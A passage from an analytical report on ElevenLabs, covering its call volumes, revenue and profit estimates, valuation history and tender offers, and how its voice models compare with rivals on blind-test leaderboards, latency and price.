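Two figures for use of the agents seem to contradict each other. In January, Gülen wrote that companies used ElevenLabs' technology for more than 50,000 calls a month, citing a post by the company on X. In September, ElevenLabs (2026) reported over 15 million conversations a week when it announced a new chief revenue officer. Later that month, it said this was three times the February level.

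A third of 15 million is 5 million a week, or about 22 million a month. That is more than 400 times the January figure. No business grows that much in a few weeks, so the two numbers must measure different things.

The January number almost certainly does not cover all customers. Sacra describes a deployment in the Czech Republic that handles about 5,000 calls a day, or about 150,000 a month from a single customer. Sacra also reports a total of more than 33 million conversations by 2 million agents. Even that total, which must be fairly old because ElevenLabs counted 10 million agents by September, would have taken 55 years to reach at 50,000 calls a month. The most natural explanation is that some large customers each handle more than 50,000 calls a month, and someone left out the word "each".

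Part of the remaining gap may come from the change from "calls" to "conversations". ElevenAgents also answers text chats, and ElevenLabs has not said whether it counts developers' tests or callers who hang up after a few seconds. The 10 million agents have 15 million conversations a week, an average of 1.5 each. Most of them must be experiments that hardly anyone talks to, while a small number of big deployments handle nearly all the conversations. About 430 deployments the size of the Czech one would produce the whole volume.

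ElevenLabs reported that ElevenAgents' ARR had also more than tripled since February, but gave no dollar amount. A straight line between the year-end figure and Sacra's estimate for March puts total ARR at about $390 million in early February, so it grew by about $210 million to reach $600 million in September. If sales of the other products did not shrink, ElevenAgents added at most $210 million. Since its ARR at least tripled, that increase made up at least two-thirds of its September ARR, which therefore was at most about $315 million.

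Fifteen million conversations a week is 780 million a year, so ElevenLabs earns at most about 40 cents from each. The true average is probably much lower, since spending by creators and developers also grew. In Meyer and colleagues' simulated bank calls, the models alone cost about 2 to 15 cents a call. An agent business that charges between those amounts and 40 cents would fit both the claimed volume and the claimed ARR. Fifteen million weekly conversations is therefore plausible, though no outsider has confirmed it.

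Volume and revenue rose by similar multiples, so the average revenue per conversation can't have changed much between February and September. ElevenLabs was not obviously using large discounts to increase volume.

### What it costs to run, and the $116 million estimate

Forbes estimated that ElevenLabs "netted" $116 million in the same twelve months that it took in $193 million, a margin of 60 percent. Forbes does not say in the video how it reached this figure or whether the company supplied any of the numbers.

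If $116 million was net profit, ElevenLabs' total expenses that year were $77 million. Forbes put the staff at 300. At an average of $150,000 each in salary, taxes and benefits, which is modest for a company that hires AI researchers in London and San Francisco, they would have cost $45 million, leaving $32 million for all other expenses.

ElevenLabs' other expenses are considerable. It has to train its voice models and run them for every customer, and it gives free users some of that computing. It also pays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for language models that can write its agents' replies. The Next Web put these payments at tens of millions of dollars a year by July 2026, when the company was about three times its average size during Forbes' twelve months. More than 1,000 contractors label its audio data. By July 2026 it had also paid over $22 million to people who license their voices,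 some of it presumably during those twelve months. It also pays for offices, marketing and lawyers.

So $77 million is a tight budget, but a possible one. The staff was smaller earlier in the year, and ElevenLabs may spend less on computing than companies that train large language models, because Staniszewski says its research relies more on better model designs than on scale. Forbes may also have left out some costs, such as shares given to employees or training models. Or the estimate may be closer to gross profit, which subtracts only the direct cost of serving customers. A 60 percent net margin would be extraordinary for a software company, especially one more than doubling in size each year, but 60 percent would be an ordinary gross margin.

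Even if the estimate was right for 2025, it is a poor guide to 2026. ElevenLabs grew from 530 employees in May to 800 in September, and ARR per employee fell from about $1.1 million at the end of 2025 to $750,000. The agent business is also more expensive to run than the old one. Most phone conversations need an outside language model, which reading an audiobook aloud does not. ElevenLabs also sends engineers and researchers to work with large customers on their agents, while creators can sign up on their own.

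The Next Web reports that ElevenLabs is exploring language models of its own as a hedge against depending on its suppliers. That might eventually lower the fees it pays them, but training the models would first add to its costs. ElevenLabs gave ARR in its February and May funding announcements but did not mention profit in either.

### The accounts on file

The only ElevenLabs accounts that are easy to find are those of a British company, Eleven Labs Ltd, and they cover only a small part of the business. Endole's *Eleven Labs Ltd*, a page that summarises official filings, shows 22 employees at the end of 2024, £629,000 in the bank and net assets of about £301,000. The company used the short format for small companies and reported no turnover. By then ElevenLabs had raised about $101 million and its ARR had passed $100 million. Eleven Labs Ltd has a single shareholder, which suggests that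 it is a subsidiary and that most of the group's money and sales are in other companies.

ElevenLabs may well have audited accounts for the whole group. Large investors often insist on them, and it would be unusual for Wellington and T. Rowe Price, which led the September tender offer, to have bought without seeing detailed finances. But they have no duty to disclose what they saw.

The public will probably have to wait for a stock market listing to see ElevenLabs' audited results. Staniszewski suggested in November that preparations could start in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *ElevenLabs IPO preparations could start in 2028, says its CEO*), while 杨 reported a firmer goal of being ready by 2028. The new finance chief, Ethan Tandowsky, helped take the payments company Adyen public in 2018. A prospectus usually covers only the latest two or three financial years, so if ElevenLabs lists in 2029 or later,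 its audited results for 2025 may never come out, and nobody outside the company will be able to check the $116 million.

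## ElevenLabs' valuation from 2022 to the end of 2026

ElevenLabs sold its first shares in 2022 at a valuation of $9 million. In September 2026, buyers bought shares at a valuation of $22 billion, and two months later Bloomberg reported talks at $33 billion.

| Date | Valuation | Kind of deal | Amount | Lead buyers |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| 2022 | $9 million | Primary, first round | about $2 million | not stated |
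| May 2023 | about $100 million | Primary | $19 million | not stated |
| January 2024 | $1.1 billion | Primary, Series B | $80 million | Andreessen Horowitz |
| January 2025 | $3.3 billion | Primary, Series C | $180 million | Andreessen Horowitz, ICONIQ |
| September 2025 | $6.6 billion | Tender offer | $100 million | Sequoia, ICONIQ |
| February 2026 | $11 billion | Primary, Series D | $500 million | Sequoia |
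| September 2026 | $22 billion | Tender offer | $300 million | Wellington, T. Rowe Price |
| November 2026 | $33 billion | Early talks on a new round | not stated | none named |

The early valuations are less certain than the later ones. ElevenLabs itself gave the $9 million figure, four years later. Confino (2024), in *Another AI unicorn*, took the $100 million figure from PitchBook's database and the $1.1 billion figure from one person familiar with the deal.

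Dilution makes a shareholder's gain smaller than the rise in valuation. Between the Series C and the Series D, for example, the valuation rose 3.33-fold and the share price 3.10-fold.

### The tender offers

Unlike the primary rounds, the tender offers brought ElevenLabs no new money. The first, in September 2025, let staff sell $100 million of shares. ElevenLabs' *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation* names the buyers as Sequoia, ICONIQ, Andreessen Horowitz, Smash Capital, World Innovation Lab and "a number of other insiders". So the investors who doubled the company's valuation that month mostly owned shares already, and there is little sign that an outside investor helped set the price.

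The staff who sold did worse than those who waited. Five months later Sequoia led the Series D at a valuation two-thirds higher, and at the September 2026 price the shares that staff had sold for $100 million were worth roughly $300 million. Selling was still reasonable, since it exchanged an uncertain gain for cash when most of their wealth was in one young company.

ElevenLabs held a second $100 million tender offer in May 2026. The price was presumably at or near that of the Series D, since the company later compared its September valuation with February's.

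The $300 million offer in September 2026 had more outside buyers. EQT, Goldman Sachs, the Singaporean state investor GIC, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Sapphire Ventures and BDT & MSD bought ElevenLabs shares for the first time. Wellington, one of the offer's two leaders, had joined the Series D in May at the $11 billion valuation. It was now buying at twice that valuation, although ARR had grown by only about a fifth since then. ElevenLabs did not name Sequoia among the buyers, but it did not present its list as complete.

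ElevenLabs called the $300 million deal an employee tender offer, but *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* (Dina, 2026) and *ElevenLab’s valuation doubles to $22BN, as completes $300M employee tender offer* (Tech.eu, 2026) both report that existing investors sold shares too. No one has published how much each group sold. If staff sold all of it, the average would be $375,000 for each of the company's 800 employees. If early investors sold a large part, some of the people who knew the company best thought $22 billion was a good valuation at which to reduce their holdings.

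Companies use such sales to keep staff who might otherwise leave for a rival or press for a stock market listing. Staniszewski told the news site Sifted that the September offer would help ElevenLabs hire and keep researchers, according to Dina.

The Next Web's *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark* (2026) argues that a price set by a tender offer gets less scrutiny than one set in a primary round, because the company has to disclose less. The difference may be small here, since ElevenLabs did not publish accounts for its primary rounds either. A more serious problem is that the $300 million tender offer covers only 1.4 percent of the company at a $22 billion valuation. The price shows what buyers would pay for a small, scarce block of shares, and a holder who tried to sell a fifth of the company might well get a lower price per share.

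### Price and revenue

ElevenLabs' valuation at each deal was a fairly steady multiple of the latest available ARR figure until the autumn of 2026. Those ARR figures were often weeks or months old, so the table also gives an estimate of ARR on the date of each deal, using linear interpolation between the known figures.

| Deal | Valuation | Latest ARR figure | Multiple | Estimated ARR on the date | Multiple |
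|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | $3.3 billion | $90 million | 37 | $140 million | 24 |
| September 2025 | $6.6 billion | $200 million | 33 | $233 million | 28 |
| February 2026 | $11 billion | $330 million | 33 | $390 million | 28 |
| September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 million | 37 | $660 million | 33 |
| November 2026 (talks) | $33 billion | $700 million | 47 | $700 million | 47 |

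The figures in the January 2025 row are the least reliable. The $90 million is an outside estimate from the previous autumn, published in *ElevenLabs revenue, growth, and valuation* (Asplund, 2024). The $140 million is based on Staniszewski's account of how long ElevenLabs took to add each $100 million. No ARR figure is available for the earlier rounds.

On the latest published figures, ElevenLabs' valuation and revenue grew by almost the same proportion, each reaching about 6.7 times its January 2025 level by September 2026. This agrees with SiliconANGLE's *Voice AI startup ElevenLabs more than triples valuation in $500M round* (2026), which attributes the February increase in valuation to sales growth. On the estimated figures, the ratio of valuation to revenue rose from 24 to 28 between January and September 2025, stayed at 28 in February 2026 and reached 33 that September.

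The multiple falls between deals because revenue grows while the official valuation stays the same. Investors who joined the Series D in May paid 22 times the ARR that ElevenLabs announced that day. By September, $11 billion was 18 times ARR, and the tender offer then doubled the multiple.

A price of $33 billion would break the pattern. ARR rose by a sixth between the September and November figures, so a price that rose in proportion would be about $25.7 billion. The other $7.3 billion would come from buyers paying more for each dollar of revenue, even though growth had slowed. ARR doubles in eight months at the 9 percent monthly growth that ElevenLabs averaged early in 2026, but takes fourteen at the more recent 5 percent. Investors normally pay a lower multiple when growth slows, because they have to wait longer for revenue to justify the price.

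The new round may not start until early 2027. If ElevenLabs keeps adding about $29 million of ARR a month, its ARR will be roughly $800 million by the end of February, and a $33 billion valuation would be 41 times that. For the multiple to fall back to September's 37, ARR would have to reach $900 million, which would happen around June at the same pace.

### The talks at $33 billion

Bloomberg's report of 25 November relied on anonymous sources. Stanciuc relays a claim that some investors wanted the round to start sooner than planned. ElevenLabs had not announced a deal by early December.

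Earlier leaks about ElevenLabs' valuation were accurate. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported talks at $11 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Voice AI Startup ElevenLabs Eyes $11 Billion Valuation*, and ElevenLabs announced that valuation within weeks. In July Bloomberg reported talks at about $22 billion, and the September offer matched that figure.

A third leak has not come true so far. Bloomberg reported on 17 September that ElevenLabs wanted to raise more than $500 million and that the Scaleup Europe Fund might take part, according to *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fund has €5 billion, including €1 billion from the European Commission, and is meant to help large startups raise money without turning to American investors. EQT, the Swedish firm that manages the fund, bought ElevenLabs shares in the tender offer less than two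 weeks later, but ElevenLabs did not mention the fund and announced no primary round. The round planned for 2027 may be the same one, postponed until ElevenLabs could sell shares at a higher price.

### Multiples of eleven

Every ElevenLabs valuation since January 2024 is a multiple of $1.1 billion. The company chooses these figures as a play on its name, and Stanciuc notes that its job advertisements mention the practice. In June 2026, Poland's state development bank bought an $11 million stake through its venture arm. The first two valuations may also be multiples of $11 million. If $9 million was a pre-money figure, adding about $2 million of new cash makes $11 million, and PitchBook's $100 million could be a rounded $99 million.

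The habit is harmless, but it makes the valuations less informative to outsiders. Without it, the two sides might have settled on $19 billion or $24.5 billion in September. If they considered only multiples of $11 billion, any estimate of the company's worth between $16.5 billion and $27.5 billion, or between 27 and 46 times ARR, would have been rounded to $22 billion. Steps of $1.1 billion would limit the error to 2.5 percent, but the company has used only $11 billion steps since reaching that valuation.

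So the small rise in the multiple from 33 to 37 could just be rounding. The rise to 47 is harder to explain that way, because even $27.5 billion, the lowest price that would round to $33 billion, is 39 times the November ARR.

### Synthesia, Mistral and Cohere

Stanciuc calls $33 billion steep next to the prices of similar companies and gives two examples. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, reached a valuation of $4 billion in January 2026 on about $140 million of yearly revenue, or 29 times revenue. ElevenLabs' Series D, a few weeks later, valued the company at 33 times ARR, and the price in the talks would be a much higher multiple.

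Mistral, a French developer of language models, supports the opposite conclusion. In September it was valued at €21 billion, or about $24 billion at $1.15 to the euro. That is 60 times the $400 million in revenue it had passed early in the year. The revenue figure was out of date by September, so the true multiple was lower, but Mistral would have needed about $660 million in revenue to match ElevenLabs' multiple of 37.

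Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025) reports a $7 billion valuation and $150 million of annualised revenue for Cohere, a Canadian company that also makes language models. That is also a multiple of 47. A price of $33 billion for ElevenLabs would therefore be high for a company that sells finished media software but ordinary for one that develops language models. Buyers would have to decide which kind of company ElevenLabs resembles. They would also have to judge how fast each of these companies is growing, because a revenue multiple does not account for growth.

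### What a buyer at $11 billion needs

Suppose an investor bought at the Series D price in February 2026, plans to hold the shares for five years and wants a return of 25 percent a year. That is a demanding target, but a normal one for a risky private company. The value of the investor's shares has to triple:

$11 billion × 1.25⁵ = $33.6 billion

ElevenLabs will also issue shares to staff and new investors. If that increases the number of shares by 15 percent, the company has to be worth $38.6 billion in early 2031. By then it will probably be growing more slowly, and investors may value it on profit. If they pay 30 times annual profit, that profit needs to be $1.29 billion. At a net margin of 25 percent, this requires $5.1 billion of ARR (treating ARR as a year's revenue). To get there from $330 million, ARR would have to grow by 73 percent a year for five years.

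Revenue has to rise nearly sixteenfold for the share price to triple because the company's valuation would fall from 33 to 7.5 times ARR. The 30, the 15 percent and the margins are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table changes only the margin.

| Net margin in 2031 | ARR needed for a 25% return | Growth needed per year | Return per year if ARR reaches $5.1 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
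| 15% | $8.6 billion | 92% | 13% |
| 25% | $5.1 billion | 73% | 25% |
| 35% | $3.7 billion | 62% | 34% |

With the same sales, a margin of 15 percent instead of 25 cuts the investor's return by about half. That range of margins is narrow compared with the uncertainty about ElevenLabs' current profit. If Forbes' disputed estimate of a 60 percent margin is right, the margins in all three rows would be cautious, but heavier spending on staff and outside language models could push the actual margin below the lowest of the three.

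ElevenLabs has recently been growing faster than it needs to. To get from $700 million of ARR in November 2026 to $5.1 billion by early 2031, it would have to grow about 61 percent a year, and its recent pace of 5 percent a month is equivalent to about 80 percent a year. But that pace has been falling. In dollars, ElevenLabs has been adding about $29 million a month, and if it kept adding that amount, ARR would be only about $2.2 billion in early 2031 and the investor would earn around 5 percent a year.

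A purchase at $33 billion would be harder to justify. Under the same assumptions, ElevenLabs would need to increase its ARR from $800 million in early 2027 to $15.4 billion five years later, or by 81 percent a year. Very few companies of that size have sustained such growth for that long.

Investors do not have to wait for this if someone else will pay more for their shares in the meantime. A Series D investor able to sell at the September price would have doubled their money in under eight months, regardless of what ElevenLabs earns in 2031. Those earnings matter most to investors who still own shares when private buyers stop raising the price.

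### The wait for a listing

Staniszewski's public timetable for an IPO has shifted slightly. In March 2026 he wanted ElevenLabs to be ready within two to three years, according to The Next Web. In September he gave Sifted a range of two to two and a half years, or late 2028 to early 2029. *The Information* ran a report that month headlined *ElevenLabs Hires CFO, Eyes 2028 IPO*. His November remark about starting preparations in 2028 points to a listing in 2029 or later. None of these statements commits the company to a date, and each further tender offer makes it easier to wait.

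Those who think the price is fair can point to growth, since ARR doubled in the first eleven months of 2026. They also expect the market to become much larger. Dina reports Staniszewski's prediction that within three to five years, people dealing with a business will assume they are talking to an AI unless they learn otherwise. Emma Norchet of T. Rowe Price argues that ElevenLabs has a structural advantage because it develops the models, builds the products and sends its own engineers to install them, so it can make improvements at every stage. Her firm had just bought shares in the company, but her claim can be tested. If she is right, customers should stay with ElevenLabs when a cheaper voice model appears.

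Such models already exist. Dina names Alibaba's open-source Qwen, which can generate speech and clone voices, and Fish Audio, a rival based in Palo Alto. A free or cheap model limits what ElevenLabs can charge for the voice itself, even though it does not replace a whole agent platform. That limit could move ElevenLabs from the middle row of the table to the top one even if it lost no customers.

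The other danger is a fall in stock market valuations. Investors' doubts about the returns on AI spending were already weighing on share prices in November. If shares sold for 20 times profit in 2031 instead of 30, an investor who bought at $11 billion would earn 15 percent a year even if ElevenLabs met the sales and margin targets. Private investors are more optimistic for now, and Stanciuc suggests that Anthropic's record IPO, which raised $107.3 billion and made its early backers a lot of money, may be encouraging them. That would help explain why the price in the talks rose so much faster than ElevenLabs' revenue.

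## ElevenLabs against its rivals on quality and price

Cheaper voice models limit what ElevenLabs can charge more tightly if customers can't hear a difference. By August 2026, listeners in blind tests preferred several of these models to Eleven v3, which ElevenLabs had released the same month as its Series D.

### How blind votes become a score

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, plays listeners two clips of the same text without saying which model made each, and they must pick one. According to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most ratings come from a paid panel, and panelists who rate English clips must be native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

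A statistical method called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores. It assumes that each voice model has a single strength, and that the gap between two strengths determines how often listeners prefer one model to the other. A program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, so it can compare two models even if few people have heard them side by side. The results use the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess:

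Chance that a listener prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Artificial Analysis fixes one model's score at 1,000 and measures the others against it, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A 100-point difference means that listeners prefer the higher-scoring model 64 percent of the time.

On 2 August 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* gave 1,229 points to Simba 3.2, a model from the reading-app company Speechify, and 1,173 to Eleven v3. The 56-point gap predicts that listeners would choose Simba 58 percent of the time and Eleven v3 the other 42 percent. Simba's lead is larger than the two margins of error combined, which are 16 points for Simba and 12 for Eleven v3. Allowing for both, listeners would choose Simba roughly 55 to 61 percent of the time.

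| Model, 2 August 2026 | Rank | Score | Chance of beating Eleven v3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speechify Simba 3.2 | 1 | 1,229 ± 16 | 58% |
| Alibaba Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 2 | 1,227 ± 16 | 58% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 3 | 1,212 ± 13 | 56% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 5 | 1,202 ± 14 | 54% |
| Eleven v3 | 10 | 1,173 ± 12 | – |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro (open-weight) | 20 | 1,123 ± 14 | 43% |
| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | 26 | 1,102 ± 12 | 40% |
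| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 29 | 1,097 ± 11 | 39% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 35 | 1,081 ± 11 | 37% |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-2 | 43 | 1,062 ± 14 | 35% |
| Kokoro 82M (open-weight) | 48 | 1,055 ± 11 | 34% |

The older models in the table show that ElevenLabs never had a large lead by this measure. Multilingual v2 dates from August 2023 and OpenAI's TTS-1 HD from that November, and today's listeners rate them almost equally. ElevenLabs took two and a half years to get from Multilingual v2 to v3, which listeners prefer to the older model 61 percent of the time.

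### Four leaders in four months

On 4 June Artificial Analysis ranked Eleven v3 third, with a score of 1,176, behind models from Google and the voice company Inworld. By 22 June an Alibaba model was first and no ElevenLabs model was in the top five. In August Eleven v3 scored only three points lower than in June but ranked tenth, because rivals had released better models.

ElevenLabs caught up within weeks. On 21 August its v3 Conversational model scored 1,220, according to Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis*. The nine-point gap to Simba's score earlier in the month is well inside the margin of error.

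Eleven v4 and a faster version, v4 Turbo, followed on 28 September. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes a new architecture and a new way of capturing a speaker's identity, meant to keep a voice steady over a long recording. Users can add directions to the script in plain words, asking for a laugh, an angry tone or the sound of light rain. The founders said that Artificial Analysis ranked v4 first, and two days later ElevenLabs (2026) wrote that both models were leading independent benchmarks.

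A model can rank first by two points, as Simba did in August, or by a hundred. The founders also cited blind tests in which v4 beat competing models 65 to 81 percent of the time, or about 75 percent on average. A 75 percent win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points, wider than the gap between first and forty-fifth place in August. Even a 65 percent win rate against an opponent as good as Simba 3.2 would put v4 at about 1,337, far above any earlier model.

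Those percentages are worth discounting. When v3 left its trial phase, Reeve reported in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available* that users preferred it to the trial version 72 percent of the time. Taken at face value, that puts the trial version's score at about 1,009, well below the three-year-old Multilingual v2. The trial version may have been that unstable, but a company that runs its own test also picks the scripts, voices and opponents, and its percentages don't convert cleanly into anyone else's scores.

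ElevenLabs was also one of three companies to top a ranking in September. On the 23rd, Google launched two models that took first and second place on a benchmark from the voice startup Hume AI, according to Deutscher's (2026) *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*. By the 28th, Alibaba's newer Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS ranked first at Artificial Analysis with a score of 1,177, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*.

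Alibaba and ElevenLabs could both have been right, because Artificial Analysis runs two contests. In its Provider Voice Arena, which produced the scores in the table, each model speaks in its company's own voices. In the Controlled Voice Arena, where Alibaba led, every model clones the same recorded speakers. A pleasant stock voice therefore helps only in the Provider Voice Arena. That contest is more relevant to an author choosing a narrator from a library, while the controlled one is more relevant to a bank that wants agents to speak in its own brand voice. Artificial Analysis calculates the two sets of scores separately, so Alibaba's 1,177 is not comparable with Simba's 1,229.

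### What short clips can't test

Artificial Analysis asks members of the public who vote in its *Speech Arena* to listen to at least three seconds of each clip. That is long enough to notice a robotic tone, but not to tell whether a narrator's voice drifts over a ten-hour audiobook or whether an agent sounds sympathetic after the caller has explained the problem twice.

The test also uses only one recording per model for each text, so it may miss occasional errors by a model that usually reads well. Artificial Analysis also plays clean, loudness-matched audio, while a telephone line removes much of the detail that separates a good model from a very good one. An insurer could reasonably choose a cheaper model if its callers can't hear the difference.

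A wrong digit in a policy number matters more to that insurer than a slightly flat tone. Artificial Analysis tests for such mistakes separately, with at least three reviewers marking whether a model read out email addresses, codes, dates and place names correctly.

Results can also change with the language. VoiceArena's *TTS Benchmark* (2026) collected 44,387 evaluations across several languages in June and ranked Google's Gemini first by 15.8 percentage points. That was a far bigger lead than Google ever had among English speakers at Artificial Analysis. Evaluators could tag faults such as missing or added words. The test predates v4, which ElevenLabs says handles rhythm and accent better across more than 90 languages.

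### Speed, transcription and conversation

Coval, a company that tests voice agents, measured how long text-to-speech services take to produce their first audio. Syftly's *Lowest latency text-to-speech API* reports Coval's May 2026 medians as 188 ms for Cartesia, 264 ms for ElevenLabs and 313 ms for Deepgram, and says such figures are well above what the vendors advertise.

ElevenLabs claims that v4 Turbo takes a median of about 150 ms to produce audible speech, compared with 262 to 814 ms for the competitors on its chart. Coval had timed Cartesia at 188 ms, so either the chart omits Cartesia's fastest model or the two tests started and stopped timing at different points. Silence at the start of the audio could explain the difference. Artificial Analysis includes that silence, so a service that sends audio after 100 ms but begins with 250 ms of silence scores 350 ms.

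Even if the claim holds up, callers will barely notice the difference. In the clinic call described at the start, speech synthesis took 243 ms of a wait of about 1,860 ms. Cutting it to 150 ms would shorten the wait by 5 percent, and by a smaller share when the agent has to look something up.

In transcription, ElevenLabs is one of several good suppliers. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) introduced a test that scores live transcription on delay and word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. Models from Cartesia, ElevenLabs and Deepgram were among those that no other model beat on both measures.

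Comparisons with speech-to-speech models are less direct. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, released in May, came 43rd in the August ranking, but that ranking tests how well a model reads a script, and developers buy GPT-Realtime-2 to hold conversations. In the freight tests, the single model's main advantage was that it misheard fewer sums of money. A better synthetic voice would not help a chain of separate models hear those sums correctly.

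### The price of an hour of speech

Vendors price speech by the character, the token, the minute or the monthly plan. Artificial Analysis converts these prices into dollars per million characters, assuming that a minute of speech takes 825 characters, or about 150 words, and an hour takes 49,500. The prices below are from early August, before v4 and Google's September models came out, except for Deepgram's, which is a June figure from Syftly's *Most natural text-to-speech voice*.

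| Model | Per million characters | Per hour of speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eleven v3 | $100 | $4.95 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | $50 | $2.48 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | $49 | $2.43 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | $30 | $1.49 |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | $30 | $1.49 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $18.30 | $0.91 |
| Speechify Simba 3.2 | $10 | $0.50 |
| Kokoro 82M, run by a hosting company | $0.65 | $0.03 |

Some of these conversions are rough. Syftly lists the same Google model at $12 and warns that token-based headline prices understate the true cost. Large customers also negotiate unpublished discounts.

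Kokoro is free to download, so a company can avoid the three-cent charge for the hosted version by running it on its own server. If the server costs $1 an hour, or $720 a month, it is cheaper than Eleven v3 once the company needs 145 hours of speech a month, but cheaper than hosted Kokoro only above roughly 22,000 hours. Small users who want an open model are better off renting it, which also saves them from paying an engineer to maintain it.

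For a creator, the price differences are minor. A ten-hour audiobook costs about $50 with Eleven v3 and $9 with Gemini, and many authors would pay the extra $41 for a narrator they like. An agent business that generates a million minutes of speech a month would pay $82,500 for Eleven v3, $41,250 for Flash and about $15,100 for Gemini. Price matters more to these businesses, and ElevenLabs has been moving towards them as customers.

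### Falling prices and margins

List prices for each company's best model have changed little since 2025. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, charges $100 per million characters for its top speech model, the same as for its March 2025 version. Cartesia kept the price of Sonic at $49 between October 2025 and May 2026 while the model's score rose from 1,071 to 1,202. Google, however, charges twice as much for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS as for the December 2025 version.

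The price of a given quality has fallen sharply. Among models released by the end of 2025 and still listed in August, MiniMax's Speech 2.6 HD scored highest, at 1,132, and was priced at $100. Simba 3.2 costs a tenth as much, and listeners would prefer it to Speech 2.6 HD 64 percent of the time.

ElevenLabs' prices have fallen over a longer period. Sacra puts its early price at about 16 cents a minute. In August, Eleven v3 cost about 8 cents and Flash about 4. Its premium over Cartesia seems to have shrunk too. Sacra's *ElevenLabs quality versus cheaper rivals* mentions an analysis in which ElevenLabs cost about five times as much per minute in voice agents. By August, Flash cost almost the same as Cartesia's Sonic, and Eleven v3 cost about twice as much. Part of the change may come from comparing different plans.

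The effect of a price cut on margins depends on how fast computing costs fall. Suppose ElevenLabs sells $100 of speech that costs $40 to generate. If it halves the price and its costs stay the same, its profit falls from $60 to $10, and it has to sell six times as much speech to earn $60 again. If its costs also halve, it has to sell only twice as much. A new architecture such as v4's could lower those costs or raise them.

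Sacra also points out that companies already mix suppliers within one agent product. They can send routine calls to a cheaper voice supplier and use ElevenLabs only where tone matters. ElevenLabs would then keep the customer but handle few of its call minutes.

### Google, OpenAI and the open models

Google is the large AI lab best placed to overtake ElevenLabs. Its September models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite, offer more than 2,000 ready-made voices and can copy a voice from a 30-second sample. Flash TTS covers 130 languages. Google also has models for voice agents, transcription and translation, and it uses its speech models in its own products, such as Gemini Notebook and Google Vids. It builds its own language models, while ElevenLabs pays for them, and it could sell speech at a loss for years to win cloud customers.

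Google can also hire the specialists. In January 2026 Google DeepMind reportedly hired Alan Cowen, the chief executive of Hume AI, and several of its engineers. By September Cowen was a co-author of Google's announcement of the new speech models, which reported their success on Hume's benchmark. The result may well be correct, but Cowen had founded the company that designed the test and was by then working for Google.

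Specialists can be undercut by much cheaper models of similar quality. Hume's Octave 2 scored 1,052 and cost $87.50 per million characters in August, nearly as much as Eleven v3. Kokoro scored 1,055 at less than a hundredth of Octave 2's price.

OpenAI's best entry in the August ranking was still TTS-1 HD, from 2023. Its 2026 releases, GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live-1, try to make separate speech synthesis unnecessary, so ElevenLabs could lose business even with the best voice on the leaderboard. The new models are still expensive for simply reading text aloud. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-Realtime-2 at the equivalent of $9.48 an hour, almost twice the price of Eleven v3, although that figure includes some of the model's reasoning.

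Open models have improved quickly enough that Hugging Face launched a ranking for them, the *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), on 30 September. But they have not been catching up with the best commercial models. The top open model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, was 87 points behind the leader on 4 June and 106 behind on 2 August. Fish Audio's newer S2.1 Pro scores higher but is not open-weight, and companies that give models away have an obvious reason to keep their best one for paying customers.

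Open models are still good enough for many uses. Listeners would choose S2 Pro over Eleven v3 in 43 percent of comparisons, and Kokoro over Eleven v3 in 34 percent. A business that reads out delivery times has little reason to pay 150 times as much for a voice that more listeners prefer.

### ElevenLabs' reply

ElevenLabs argues that a specialist can stay ahead in research. Like its investor T. Rowe Price, it also sees an advantage in building models and products together and sending its own engineers to install them. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that other agent builders combine parts from different vendors, while ElevenLabs tuned v4 Turbo and ElevenAgents as a single system. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) says the company added fine-tuning of its models, upgrades to ElevenAgents and a partner programme for selling to large businesses.

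The rankings support the claim about specialists, but for ElevenLabs' competitors as well as for ElevenLabs. Speechify, Inworld and Cartesia all ranked above Eleven v3 in August. Google was the only big American technology company that did, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon ranked below it. A small team with a good idea can evidently beat companies with far more computing power, and it can also beat ElevenLabs. Nothing in the 2026 results suggests that a lead in voice quality lasts longer than a few months.

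ElevenLabs' ARR grew by about 40 percent between the end of April and November, while Eleven v3 fell from third place to tenth on the leaderboard and listeners preferred models that cost a fifth or a tenth as much. If customers chose suppliers by their leaderboard rank, some of this growth should have gone to Speechify or Google.

Bloomberg reported talks at a $22 billion valuation in July, before ElevenLabs ranked first and more than two months before v4 came out. Investors may have seen the new model in advance, but the rankings published at the time did not justify doubling the valuation.

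This fits ElevenLabs' argument that it sells more than a voice, since a customer with a working agent won't replace it just because another model gained 50 points. A less flattering explanation is that customers are slow to move and will compare prices when their contracts come up for renewal. Some new customers may already have chosen cheaper suppliers, which would help explain the slower growth since the spring, although percentage growth usually slows as a company gets larger. Renewals in 2027 should help separate the two explanations, since customers who signed up in the rush of early 2026 will then know what the alternatives cost.

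### Doubts about voice itself

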